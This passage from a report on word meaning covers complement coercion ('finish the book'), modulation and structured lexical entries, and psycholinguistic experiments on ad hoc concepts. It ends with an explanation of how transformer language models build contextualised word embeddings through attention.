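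Vicente thinks verbs are different. Someone who hears only that a person cut something can infer very little until she learns what was cut. So "cut" probably has a thin meaning, and nouns like "grass" and "cake" supply most of the detail. Alexandra Spalek, a linguist he cites, suggests that the Spanish verb *cortar*, roughly "cut", describes the controlled disconnection of something connected, which covers both slicing bread and stopping traffic.

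"Bake" shows how a verb's sparse meaning can combine with a noun's more detailed one. Cakes come into being in the oven, so baking one creates it, whereas potatoes grow, so baking one only heats it. But the noun is not always enough to tell which meaning is intended. People make pizzas by baking them, yet "Bake the pizza" may only mean warming up a frozen one.

### Finishing a book, a basement and a report

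"Finish" means bringing an activity to its end, so the hearer has to know which activity. "Finish reading the book" names it, but "Finish the book" names only a thing. Linguists call the way hearers fill this gap *complement coercion*. The linguist James Pustejovsky, who developed an influential account of it in 1995, thinks that a noun's entry includes what the thing is made of, what distinguishes it from similar things, how it comes into being and what it is for. With "Finish the book", coercion would go as follows:

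1. The verb needs an activity, but "book" refers to a thing.
2. The hearer looks in the entry for "book" for a suitable activity. Books are for reading, and they come into being when someone writes them.
3. The occasion selects one of these. A teacher talking to a pupil probably means reading, and an editor talking to a novelist probably means writing.

Pustejovsky holds that "I am starting a book" means by default that the speaker is starting to read one. Vicente (2012), in *On Travis cases*, replies that the sentence can also mean that she is starting to write or print one, and that hearers have no systematic way of working out which activity is meant. His criticism also applies to "finish". The noun's entry includes some likely activities, but the hearer needs to know who is speaking to whom before choosing one.

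"Finished basement" works differently. In American English, a finished basement has walls, flooring and a ceiling that make it fit to live in. A builder whose contract asks only for bare concrete can therefore complete the work and leave the basement unfinished, which would be a contradiction if "finished" always meant that the work was complete. People have to learn this established sense, because they could not work it out just from knowing how builders make basements.

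In "The report is finished", the entry for "report" supplies the activity of writing. But choosing this sense still leaves much undecided, as the last two of these example instructions show.

| Instruction | What the hearer selects | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Return the book when you have finished it. | Reading, because books are for reading | May she skip the notes? |
| Send me your book when you have finished it. | Writing, because that is how books come into being | Can the index follow later? |
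| Show me houses with a finished basement. | The sense "fit to live in" | Will a painted concrete floor do? |
| Circulate the report for comment when it is finished. | Writing | How rough may the text be? |
| Publish the report when it is finished. | Writing | Does anyone still have to approve it? |

An assistant with a complete draft full of typing errors should circulate it but not publish it. He uses the same sense of "finished" for both instructions, so that sense cannot explain why he should circulate the draft but not publish it.

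The entry for "report" could include the difference by listing drafting, revising, proofreading and approval as stages of writing one. The occasion would then select the stage at which the report counts as finished. This might work in an office where every report goes through the same stages. But the entry would still leave open when each stage is finished, since a proofreader can stop after one reading or after five. At some point, the assistant has to think about what the manager wants to do with the report.

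### Vicente's reply to Travis

Defenders of fixed extensions usually deny that two uses of "The leaves are green" can differ in truth in the way Travis claims. Vicente accepts that they can, but denies that the sentence has the same meaning in both uses.

People know that an object can have an original surface and a different apparent one, and he counts this knowledge as part of the meaning of "leaf". "Green" makes the same contribution every time, but grammar does not settle which surface it describes. Someone sorting the painted maple leaves by colour selects the apparent surface, while a botanist selects the original one. In both cases, the hearer chooses among meanings that the words already allow. Ink can also be blue because it looks blue in the bottle or because it writes blue, and people know to consider both because they know what ink is for.

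In *What words mean and express*, Vicente adds that such pairs of readings exist only where people think the property depends on the nature of the thing. Someone who has cut a long story short can still call it a long story, but nobody can still call a long rope long after cutting it short. This restriction is useful because it explains why some sentences lack the flexibility that Travis finds in others.

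The reply works well for leaves and ink, but Vicente offers it only for some of Travis's cases. It explains the black kettles less well. Soot and black paint both cover the original metal, so the distinction between original and apparent surfaces does not separate the sooty kettle from the painted one, although a shopper may want only the painted one. The oven at 140°C is also difficult to explain. A cook who knows what ovens are for may infer that "hot" means hot enough to bake in, but the entry for "oven" does not include the right temperature for every dish.

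### Windows and recipes

Vicente assumes that the occasion selects a sense, but Pietroski (2023) argues in *One Word, Many Concepts* that sometimes it doesn't. He thinks people keep a family of concepts under a single word. On his view, the word's meaning is an instruction to fetch one of these concepts, and a phrase's meaning is an instruction to build a larger concept from the ones the hearer fetches.

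His main example uses the word "window", which can refer to a hole in a wall or to the framed pane that fills it. Click and Clack cut a hole in a cottage wall and later install a pane in it. One thinks the hole was nicer, and the other prefers the pane. A friend who always agrees with Click, but doesn't know which he preferred, says, "The window that Click preferred was nicer than the one that Clack preferred." She has made a definite claim, because she has ruled out that Click was wrong. But she can't have selected either sense of "window", since she doesn't know whether Click's window was the hole or the pane.

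People can give orders in the same way. If the friend tells an illustrator, "Draw the window that Click preferred," the illustrator has to find out from Click whether to draw a hole or a pane. He would learn nothing by asking the friend which sense of "window" she had in mind.

Pietroski argues against the idea that "window" has a wider sense covering both holes and panes. If it did, a room with a hole in one wall and an uninstalled pane on the floor would contain two windows, which sounds wrong. Likewise, someone carrying one volume that contains two Jane Austen novels is not carrying three books. He admits that counting does not settle the matter, and that a speaker might form a concept that covers both holes and panes. The friend could be using such a concept here, so the example is suggestive but not conclusive.

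Pietroski concludes that "window" has no extension, even relative to an occasion. He compares its meaning to the recipe for a Negroni, which calls for gin but does not specify a brand. Two people can understand "window" and fetch different concepts, just as two bartenders can follow the recipe and make different drinks.

### How adjusted meanings can combine by rule

Jerry Fodor objected that if hearers freely adjust the meanings of words, it is hard to see how they could still combine those meanings by rule. Recanati's answer is that hearers adjust the meanings and then combine the results. For a phrase made of two expressions, α and β, his rule is:

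I(αβ, c) = f(mod(α, c₁)(I(α, c₁)), mod(β, c₂)(I(β, c₂)))

c₁ and c₂ are the parts of the context c that bear on each expression. I(α, c₁) is the meaning of α before adjustment, but after the context has supplied referents for words like "I". The *modulation function*, mod, takes an expression and its context and returns a function that adjusts the expression's meaning. Then f combines the adjusted meanings in the usual way. In "The city is asleep", mod returns a function that replaces the city with its inhabitants. If the speaker means a word literally, mod returns a function that leaves its meaning unchanged.

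Del Pinal (2018), in *Meaning, modulation, and context*, objects that mod is too powerful. "Mary stopped the apple" can't mean that she stopped eating it, although that would usually be the most relevant interpretation and should be available if hearers could adjust words freely. Similarly, if two leaves are exactly the same green, one naturally and the other because it is painted, "Leaf A is green but leaf B isn't" can't mean that only leaf A is painted green, although that would be true and informative.

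He proposes to limit adjustment by giving most words a meaning with two parts. The *E-structure* fixes the word's extension. The *C-structure* contains general beliefs about the things in the extension, sorted into dimensions. For "gun", the entry is roughly this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| E-structure | x is a gun |
| C-structure: constitution | x has the parts of a gun |
| C-structure: appearance | x looks and feels like a gun |
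| C-structure: purpose | x is for shooting |
| C-structure: origin | someone made x for shooting |

The C-structure does not define the word, so a gun that looks like an umbrella is still a gun. But hearers can use it through *operators*, which are functions that take the whole entry and return part of it. Some return a single dimension, such as appearance. Others return the E-structure together with one or more dimensions. Del Pinal replaces mod with a more limited function:

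E-meaning of α in c = modl(α, c)(E-structure of α, C-structure of α)

For each word, modl can select only from the operators that the word's entry makes available. Normally, it selects the one that leaves the E-structure unchanged. If two words do not fit together, it selects one that makes them fit, as "Finish the book" seems to require. It can also select another operator if something in the context, such as the speaker's tone of voice, supports it.

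Suppose a stage manager says, "Put the fake gun in the props box." If "fake gun" meant only something that is not a gun, a giraffe would be one. Recanati follows the linguist Barbara Partee's account, on which the phrase works like this:

1. The standing meaning of "gun" covers only real guns.
2. mod broadens it to GUN*, which also covers things that look like guns.
3. "Fake" picks out the things in GUN* that are not real guns, so the replica goes into the box.

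In Del Pinal's system, "fake" applies to the whole entry for "gun", and modl therefore passes on both parts of the entry. "Fake" then denies the E-structure and the origin, and adds that someone made the thing to have the right appearance:

x is a fake gun = x is not a gun, and nobody made x for shooting, and someone made x to look and feel like a gun

The replica goes into the box on this account too, even if it is badly made and fools nobody. A jammed pistol stays out, because it is a gun and someone made it for shooting. Del Pinal can also distinguish similar adjectives by changing which dimensions matter. A counterfeit watch is made to look and work like the original, but an artificial heart only has to be made to work like a heart.

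The two accounts predict different readings of a story in which terrorists construct fake guns to attack a Halloween party. If hearers could modulate "gun" freely, they could take it to mean a toy gun. A fake toy gun would be a real weapon that looks like a toy, which would fit the story well. But people do not understand "fake guns" this way. Del Pinal's account can explain why, because "fake" operates on fixed dimensions of "gun", none of which provides the concept of a toy.

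### Where the list of senses ends

Structured entries therefore exclude some adjustments that hearers never make, which is an advantage over mod, but they may still allow too many. Del Pinal observes that if two people want to hang some pictures, "John began the nails" cannot mean that he began hammering them. He uses this example against free modulation, but an entry for "nail" would surely include what people do with nails, and "begin the book" is acceptable. So the information in the noun's entry cannot fully explain which adjustments hearers make.

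Entries can also include too little. A library cleaner who hears "Finish the books before you start on the floor" will understand that she should finish dusting them, but few people would say that dusting is part of the meaning of "book". If the entry included dusting, it would also have to include everything else people do with books, such as stamping or burning them. If it doesn't, the cleaner has to infer the activity from the situation rather than select it from the entry.

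Vicente accepts that he has blurred the line between knowing what a word means and knowing about the world. He counts information as part of a word's meaning if it is conventional and comes to mind quickly, and both are matters of degree. Small children may not understand "green" as describing the original colour of a painted leaf, but what they later learn about paint can become part of the concept. This is plausible for people, and it means that two competent speakers can have different lists for the same word. He thinks there is no principled list for "cut".

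Modulation also remains necessary within each sense. In Vicente's account, when "Sally is an angel" answers the question of whether Sally can look after the children, the hearer constructs a new concept by keeping some of what she knows about angels and suppressing the rest, rather than selecting one of the senses of "angel". Del Pinal's entry for "green" has separate dimensions for how much of a thing is green and how good a green it is, but the context still has to set a standard for each. The typing errors in the report raise the same problem, since an assistant that always chose the right sense of "finished" would still sometimes publish too early.

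### Whether the speaker's meaning is enough

Unnsteinsson (2014), in *Compositionality and sandbag semantics*, thinks that Recanati's adjusted meanings are unnecessary. On this view, a theory of communication needs the standing meanings of words and what the speaker means by uttering them, but not an *occasion meaning* that the word itself temporarily takes on. Someone who says that the city is asleep wants to tell her hearer about the inhabitants and does not intend to change what "city" means. Unnsteinsson compares this to hanging a hammer on a wall as a decoration, which does not change the fact that hammers are for driving nails.

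He also doubts that mod explains anything. It takes any expression in any context and returns whatever adjustment yields what the speaker meant. Such a function trivially exists, but this does not explain how hearers find the right adjustment. Stating a separate rule for each occasion instead would not help hearers on the next one. A chess player who learns only that one particular piece of wood moves diagonally has not learnt how bishops move. Likewise, knowing that "the city" once stood for its inhabitants does not tell anyone that "Homer" can stand for Homer's writings.

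He illustrates his alternative to occasion meanings with "John's book", which can refer to the book John owns or the one John wrote. If a librarian says "Fetch John's book" and her assistant infers that she means the one John wrote, the assistant knows which book to fetch. The assistant gains nothing by also supposing that the phrase has acquired the meaning "the book that John wrote".

This objection is strong against mod but weaker against Del Pinal's system, where each word has a limited set of operators that stays the same across occasions, so hearers can learn the set once and reuse it. They would still have to infer from the speaker's purposes which operator to use, as Unnsteinsson would expect.

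Del Pinal's examples also suggest that we need detailed standing meanings as well as the speaker's meaning. If a father says, "Stop the apple, we're leaving," his daughter will probably guess that he wants her to stop eating, but she will notice that he has said it wrongly. "Finish the apple, we're leaving" sounds fine. The father's intention is equally obvious both times, so the difference must come from what English speakers have learnt about "stop" and "finish". Unnsteinsson can accept this, since he agrees that the standing meaning of a sentence limits what a speaker can reasonably mean by it.

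If he is right, "finished" never acquires a special extension in "Publish the report when it is finished". What counts as following the instruction depends on what the manager meant, within the limits of the word's meaning. Suppose she never considered whether the lawyers should read the report first. Then the word's meaning and her intention may not settle whether the report is finished, and her assistant should ask her before publishing it.

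## Where the four views disagree, and what experiments on people show

Suppose a head chef tells a cook to clean a knife before chopping parsley, and a surgeon tells a nurse to clean a knife before an operation. Each washes the knife with soap and dries it, which removes all the food, blood and grease but leaves some bacteria. Most people would say that only the cook has carried out the order. Cleaning a knife means making it clean, so each view explains the difference by its account of "clean".

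| View | What "clean" is true of before anyone gives the order | The cook's washed knife | The nurse's washed knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearers build a concept for the occasion | Things free of dirt | He has complied. The order was to make it CLEAN\*, fit for preparing food. | She has not complied. The order was to make it CLEAN\*\*, fit for cutting into a patient. |
| Words have fixed extensions and people use them loosely | Only perfectly clean things | Strictly, he has not complied, but the remaining bacteria do not matter. | Strictly, she has not complied, and the remaining bacteria matter. |
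| No word has an extension apart from an occasion | Nothing settles this yet | He has complied. For chopping parsley, a washed knife counts as clean. | She has not complied. For an operation, a washed knife does not count as clean. |
| Word meanings have parts, and context selects among them | Supporters disagree | He has complied. What he knows about kitchen knives selects freedom from food and grease. | She has not complied. What she knows about surgical knives selects freedom from germs. |

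Hospital staff, however, often use "cleaning" to mean washing an instrument before sterilising it. If the surgeon meant only that, the nurse has complied.

Carston (2010) and the defenders of strict meanings agree that "clean" is true of certain things before anyone uses the word, but they disagree about which things. Del Pinal also holds that part of each word's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things it is true of, while Pietroski and Travis deny that words have extensions of their own. Suppose someone hands the washed knife to a stranger and asks whether it is clean. On the strict view, the answer is no. If Travis is right, the stranger cannot answer without some idea of why the person is asking.

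The views also differ over what the surgeon ordered. For a relevance theorist, CLEAN\*\* is part of the order's compliance condition, so the nurse disobeyed and the cook did not. A defender of strict meanings has to say that, strictly speaking, both disobeyed. That is awkward, because "I told you to clean it" seems a fair complaint from the surgeon but would not seem fair from the chef.

Finally, they disagree about what keeps "clean" from meaning just anything. Sharpening a spotless but blunt knife might be the most useful thing the cook could do, but the chef can't order that by saying "Clean the knife." Relevance theorists would say that a chef who wanted a sharp knife would have saved the cook effort by asking for one. Lasersohn could say that being sharp is not close to being clean, and Del Pinal that no dimension of "clean" concerns sharpness. Travis would say that the word's standing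 meaning makes the order about cleanness, whatever counts as clean on the occasion.

Lasersohn's limit is too tight for some uses. A gangster who asks for a clean knife may want one that the police cannot connect with a crime. He would then accept a greasy knife but not a spotless one used in last week's stabbing. No set of near misses would include the greasy knife and exclude the spotless one, so a defender of strict meanings has to treat this use of "clean" as a separate sense or a figure of speech.

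Psychologists have mostly studied whether anything about a word's meaning is stable before adjustment. They test what knowledge the word brings to mind and whether that knowledge is the same each time, but they don't test the word's extension directly.

### Categories that people make up for a purpose

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, they judge a robin to be a bird more quickly than a penguin, and mention it sooner when they list birds. In 1983 Lawrence Barsalou, from whom relevance theorists took the idea of ad hoc concepts, found the same for categories that people invent to reach a goal, even though the members may have little else in common. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, give examples such as things for a tourist to do in Beijing,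 foods to eat on a diet and ways to stay awake on a long drive.

So people can build a category on the spot that behaves in some ways like a familiar one. This makes it more believable that a cook could build CLEAN\* in a moment. But as Athanasopoulos and colleagues point out, Barsalou seems to have treated ad hoc categories as a special class. His experiments on them do not show that people also build the category of birds each time they need it.

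Barsalou's later work raised doubts about familiar categories too. In 1987 he argued that people's judgements of what is typical are unstable. The psychologists Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had already concluded that putting a word in context completely restructures these judgements. *Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024) begins its review of such evidence with a 1993 result of Barsalou's. He asked people to define words such as "bird", and again two weeks later, and only about 66% of their two definitions overlapped.

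Neither result shows that the extension of "bird" changes. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is just as much a bird as a robin is. A turkey may become more typical than a robin when people are thinking about Christmas dinner, but robins are still birds. Someone who mentions feathers in one definition and leaves them out two weeks later has not changed her mind about which animals are birds. Two thirds is also a high overlap if people make up their definitions as they speak.

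### Whether some knowledge comes to mind in every context

In an earlier experiment, from 1982, Barsalou looked for knowledge that does not depend on context. He proposed that some of a word's properties come to mind whenever people read the word, and others only when the context makes them relevant. On each trial, people read a sentence with its subject underlined, such as "skunk" or "roof". Several seconds later, they saw a property and had to say whether the subject had it.

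People took about as long to confirm that a skunk has a smell after "The skunk stunk up the entire neighborhood" as after "The skunk was under a large willow". But they were faster to confirm that someone can walk on a roof when the sentence described a roof creaking under a repairman than when it described a renovated roof. Barsalou concluded that properties like the skunk's smell form the core meanings of words.

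This is the best evidence for a stable core, but it has gaps. The lack of a significant difference for skunks could mean the effect of context was too small to detect. The question about smell may have brought the smell to mind, in which case the experiment shows only that people retrieve the property easily, not that it was already active. Truman and Kutas add that Barsalou's theory gives no way to tell in advance which properties belong to the core.

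Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a word brings an object's colour or shape to mind by default. Many use *priming*, in which people respond faster to a word if something related has just come to mind. Eiling Yee and colleagues found in 2012 that "emerald" sped up responses to "cucumber", which is also green, but only if people had first done a task that made them attend to colours. Diane Pecher and colleagues had already found the same for shape, with pairs such as "coin" and "button". Other researchers found effects of shared colour or shape without directing people's attention to them.

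A 2006 experiment by Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum challenges the idea of cores more directly. They measured the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is usually larger when the word fits its context poorly. Without any context, the N400 was larger for "The peanut was in love" than for "The peanut was salted". When the same sentences came in a story about a dancing peanut that was in love, the N400 was larger for "salted". If saltiness were a core property of peanuts, equally active in every context, the story should not have made "salted" the harder word to process.

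This is evidence against a core meaning that nothing can override, but researchers disagree about what the N400 measures. Readers may have had saltiness in mind but not expected it in a love story. The story also doesn't change which things the word "peanut" applies to. Readers find the hero surprising because they understand that he is a peanut. Saltiness doesn't determine whether something is a peanut, since unsalted peanuts are peanuts too.

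### What happens to "plant" when John is a cactus

The experiments so far concern words that people use literally. Relevance theorists also claim that, in narrowing and metaphor, the hearer starts with the encoded concept and then promotes some of the information attached to it and demotes the rest. Rubio-Fernández (2007) tested this for metaphors in *Suppression in metaphor interpretation*.

People heard a sentence such as "John is a cactus". They then saw a string of letters, either immediately or after 400 or 1,000 milliseconds, and had to decide whether it was a real word. Sometimes it named the category that cactuses literally belong to ("plant"), and sometimes a property that matters for the metaphor ("spike"). At the two shorter delays, both kinds of word were about equally active. After 1,000 milliseconds, words like "spike" were still active but words like "plant" were not.

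Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2001. After reading that a defence lawyer is a shark, people were faster to confirm that sharks are tenacious, and slower to confirm that sharks are good swimmers, than after reading that a hammerhead is a shark. But they did confirm that sharks are good swimmers, so they still took "shark" to apply to the fish.

The timing fits the relevance theorists' claim well. "Plant" becomes active first, as expected if hearers start from the standing meaning of "cactus", and it fades as they adjust that meaning. *The dynamics of pragmatic enrichment during metaphor processing* (2013) describes a rival account, in which context affects from the start what hearers retrieve. In a sentence such as "My job is jail", a strong enough context would make the idea of confinement available directly, without the idea of punishment. Recanati's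 theory is consistent with this account. The early activity of "plant" counts against it, unless the contexts in Rubio-Fernández's experiment were too weak to keep "plant" from becoming active.

Supporters of structured meanings can also explain the result by saying that hearers open the whole entry for "cactus" and then select the part about spikes. Rubio-Fernández adapted her method from experiments on ambiguous words, and Carston reads her results on metaphor and narrowing as showing that information becomes active and inactive in a significantly different way when hearers construct a meaning than when they choose between two. This difference is slight evidence against selection, since one might expect the patterns to match if adjusting a word were just choosing from a list of senses. It does not rule selection out, because the related senses of "school" may not behave like the unrelated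 meanings of "bank".

Rubio-Fernández (2008), in *Concept narrowing*, observes that psychologists have argued mainly over whether context affects a word's first activation or only what happens afterwards. For narrowing, she asked instead whether hearers then keep only the information relevant to the context, or keep some information regardless of context. A cook told to "Serve the fish raw", for example, might think only of sashimi or might also keep thinking of uncooked food in general.

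*Suppression of literal meaning in single and extended metaphors* (2023) reports an attempt to repeat the cactus result online, with 410 people in the final analysis. They read the sentences instead of hearing them, and the letters appeared either immediately or one second later. To measure how active "plant" was, the researchers compared responses to it after "John is a cactus" with responses after an unrelated metaphor. Again, the literal words became less active over that second, compared with the words that mattered for the metaphor.

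The researchers also wrote versions of the stories with more than one metaphor. In the ordinary version, John's girlfriend feels rejected by his distant attitude before the reader learns that he is a cactus. In the extended version, she feels pricked by his thorny attitude. After the extended version, they found no such loss, and "plant" seemed to stay active for the whole second. They take this to support Carston's suggestion that people who encounter a string of related metaphors keep the literal meaning in mind and draw conclusions from it, rather than building a new concept for each word.

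The replication succeeded, but it was limited. The researchers used only eight of the original metaphors, and they could not tell exactly when people understood each sentence. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 1.5 to 4 seconds, until the reader moved on, so some of those who saw the letters immediately afterward may have understood the metaphor well before the letters appeared.

### Whether all concepts are ad hoc

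Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the flexibility of concepts than Barsalou did. They suggest that concepts only seem stable, and that people construct every concept and word meaning anew each time they use it. On this proposal, "no idea is ever the same twice", and communication is at best good enough.

In 2015 they developed this into an argument against conceptual cores, claiming that no concept has a feature that is both necessary and sufficient. Tigers are typically large and furry, but people still call a small stone sculpture of one a tiger. In their view, what looks like a core is a pattern that researchers see when they look at many uses together, and nothing in anyone's mind corresponds to it.

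The philosopher Edouard Machery defends stable knowledge. He takes a concept to be a body of knowledge about something that people store in long-term memory and retrieve by default, meaning immediately and in any context. This knowledge need not be a definition. Machery thinks people have several different kinds of it for the same thing, and has argued that psychologists should therefore give up the notion of a concept. People can retrieve more than their default knowledge when the context calls for it, so evidence that context affects retrieval does not refute him. He and others use results like Barsalou's on skunks to argue that some retrieval does not depend on context.

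Casasanto and Lupyan can explain why definitions differ from one week to the next, but they have no good explanation for the skunks. Saying that cores appear only when researchers combine many uses doesn't help, because people would still have to retrieve the smell equally easily on each occasion. Machery has to explain the peanut in love, and could say that readers retrieve saltiness by default and then discard it, much as hearers seem to discard "plant". The sculpture of a tiger doesn't settle much, because someone who thinks "tiger" has a fixed extension can say that the sculpture is not strictly a tiger, and Del Pinal can say that calling it one draws on the dimension of appearance.

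Truman and Kutas call the debate over automatic cores fruitless and propose asking how strongly, and with what probability, each feature becomes active. They cite a 2021 experiment by Leticia Vivas and colleagues, in which people confirmed features of things without surrounding context. Participants were fastest for features that most people list when describing the thing, and slowest for those that very few people list. On this proposal, a skunk's smell comes to mind so readily that a helpful sentence adds almost nothing, while people need such a sentence to think of walking on a roof. That would explain Barsalou's result without assuming two kinds of property. It is probably the best account of these experiments, although a theory with adjustable strengths can also fit many results that nobody has yet observed.

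A word could even have a stable place in memory without any stable meaning. Stern and Piñango (2024), in *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model*, simulate this for "have". In their model, a speaker's knowledge of the word is a fixed set of links to two scales, one for how closely two things are connected and one for how far one controls the other. The word's meaning on each occasion is a temporary pattern of activity on those scales. "The oak tree has a motorcycle" sounds odd alone, but earlier experiments found that people accept it more readily after "The pine tree has a car next to it" than after "The pine tree has big branches". Stern and Piñango's reading experiment replicated earlier results and partly confirmed a new prediction of the model. They accept that a list of separate senses could also explain the effect of the preceding sentence, but think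 that other evidence, such as gradual changes in meaning over centuries, favours their scales.

The most recent work applies ad hoc cognition to an idea associated with Whorf, that the language people speak affects how they think. Athanasopoulos and colleagues introduce several studies of this kind, including one by Casasanto and others from 2025. English speakers talk about time as length ("a long night"), while Greek speakers tend to talk about it as quantity. When people estimated durations, English speakers thought a line had taken more time if it grew longer, and Greek speakers thought a container had taken more time if it filled higher. After some practice with quantity metaphors, English speakers made the same mistake about containers as Greek speakers.

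In 2007 the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to earlier research, saying that such effects only show people leaning one way or another in a vague task. Athanasopoulos and colleagues answer that this objection assumes a fixed underlying concept, which Casasanto and Lupyan deny. But the 2025 study does not rule out such a concept. The researchers can describe both groups as misled only because the line and the container took a definite time, whatever anyone thought. The training changed people's estimates without changing the length of time that "three seconds" refers to.

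### Active knowledge and what a word is true of

The same distinction limits what any of these experiments can show about extensions. A feature can be active, meaning that it affects what someone is thinking or how quickly she responds, without helping to determine whether the word applies. "Spike" stays active after "John is a cactus", but hedgehogs and railings have spikes and are not cactuses. "Plant" fades after one version of the story but not the other, although John is a prickly man and not a plant in both.

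People can also lack some of the knowledge and still apply the word correctly. Truman and Kutas describe people with movement disorders who could no longer perform or mimic actions such as brushing their teeth, but could still recognise and name a toothbrush. People can also hold a false belief about something and still use the word to refer to it. A child who believes that whales are fish may think of fish whenever she hears the word "whale", but she still uses it to talk about whales.

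On Carston's 2010 account, this is expected, because a concept's content is what it refers to, not the information in its file. Others count a little more as content. *Redefining Lexical Semantics and Pragmatics* quotes the linguist Marjolein Groefsema's description of a version of relevance theory on which the logical entry makes up a concept's content and the encyclopaedic entry only contributes to the context. On that version, being a plant is part of the content of CACTUS, but having spikes is not. So in the experiment the content faded and the background knowledge stayed. That is reasonable if hearers were building CACTUS\*, but it means that activity is a poor guide to the standing extension.

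Travis would agree that active knowledge does not fix what a word is true of, although he thinks words have no standing extension. The order "Clean the knife" still requires a sterile knife even if the nurse is thinking only about lunch when she hears it, because the occasion sets the standard.

Anyone who denies that a concept is separate from the knowledge attached to it can resist this. Leclercq denies it, and Casasanto and Lupyan seem to need something like his view to infer from changes in activity that meanings change. If a word's meaning on an occasion just is the knowledge it activates, a change in that knowledge is a change in meaning. But anyone who holds this view would then have to explain how a few active features determine which things the word is true of, and why the hedgehog is left out.

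An experiment with the knife would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a psychologist gave the order to cooks and nurses, then flashed the word "germs" and found that the nurses recognised it faster than the cooks did. All four views would have predicted this result. A relevance theorist would say that the nurses had used their knowledge of germs to build CLEAN\*\*, and Vicente could say that they had selected it from what they know about surgical knives. Lasersohn could say that they had used their knowledge of germs to judge which shortfalls they could not ignore, and Travis that they had understood what the knife was for.

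## How a language model's representation of a word changes with context

A language model represents each word in a text by a list of numbers. Researchers can inspect these numbers, whereas psychologists have to infer what a word brings to mind less directly, from reaction times and brain activity. For example, researchers can check whether the numbers for "clean" change when a text describes a knife in an operating theatre instead of a kitchen. It is harder to tell whether a change in the numbers is a change in what the word applies to.

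A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Current chatbots use a design called the *transformer*, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

### From a stored vector to a contextual one

A transformer first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores one list of numbers, called a *vector* or an *embedding*. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay the same. "Empty" therefore starts with the same vector in "The inbox is empty" and "The drum is empty".

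The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds information from other tokens by a calculation called *attention*. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, gives an informal account of it. To update the vector for "empty", a layer does the following:

1. It computes three new vectors from each token's current vector, called the token's query, key and value.
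2. It compares the query of "empty" with the key of each token by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The higher this score, the more that token will contribute.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results together.

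The usual formula does this for all the tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from becoming too large when d is large. The layer then adds each token's result to that token's existing vector.

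The example below uses invented numbers. The first number in each vector stands for messages and the second for liquids and gases. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector serves as its own query, key and value, and the example leaves out "the" and "is".

| Step | "The inbox is empty" | "The drum is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vector for "empty" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Stored vector for the noun | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
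| Dot products of "empty" with itself and with the noun | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Weights, after dividing by √2 and applying softmax | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Weighted sum of the values | (2.34, 0.33) | (0.33, 2.34) |
| New vector for "empty" | (3.34, 1.33) | (1.33, 3.34) |

Researchers often compare vectors by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The two vectors for "empty" start with a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.69 after this one layer.

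Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom have such simple interpretations. Each layer also runs many attention calculations, called *heads*, in parallel, and then processes each token's vector separately. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each. The resulting vector is called a *contextualised embedding* because it depends on the rest of the text.

### Words that come later

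In some models, such as BERT, a token's vector depends on the text on both sides of it. Most models that generate text, including the GPT series, process it from left to right, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. That is why the nouns come first in the example. In "Store the empty drum", the vector for "empty" cannot depend on "drum".

This matters for two instructions from the beginning of the report, "Make sure the bottle is empty before you recycle it" and "Make sure the bottle is empty before you refill it with medicine." The first six words are the same, so a left-to-right model has the same vector for "empty" in both at every layer, even though only the first instruction allows a few drops to remain.

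The model can still respond differently to the two instructions, because the vector for "medicine" can include information from "bottle" and "empty". So can the vectors at every later position, including those the model uses to produce its answer. But anyone who looked for an ad hoc concept EMPTY\* only in the vector for "empty" would wrongly conclude that the purpose of the bottle had made no difference.

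### How much the vectors vary

Before 2018, most systems used only *static* embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context, so all the senses of "raw" shared a single vector. Contextualised embeddings then replaced them, which raised the question of whether a model gave each use of a word its own vector or in effect picked from a short list with one vector per sense.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with context in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He collected words that occurred in at least five different contexts and calculated the average cosine similarity between each word's vectors across those contexts. He corrected for the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the word. In GPT-2's last layer, even two words chosen at random had a similarity of almost 1.

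After this correction, a word's vectors became less alike from lower to upper layers. In every layer of every model, a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) also concludes that static embeddings would be a poor substitute for BERT's, and reports that some words, such as "weight" and "family", fall into stable groups of uses much more readily than others, such as "duty".

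Ethayarajh found that the vectors for words like "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most across contexts, although these words have few distinct senses. He inferred that the variety of contexts a word appears in causes this variation, and that the models do not simply assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. That seems right, though a word's vectors could still cluster around its senses and vary within each cluster. His result also means that a word's vector can change a lot while its meaning stays the same.

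More recent work suggests that similarity between vectors is an unreliable guide even to differences of sense. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three left-to-right models ranging in size from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B. They used sentence pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse." The two vectors for an ambiguous word differed most in the middle layers. In the late layers the vectors became more alike, but the next-word predictions read from them grew further apart.

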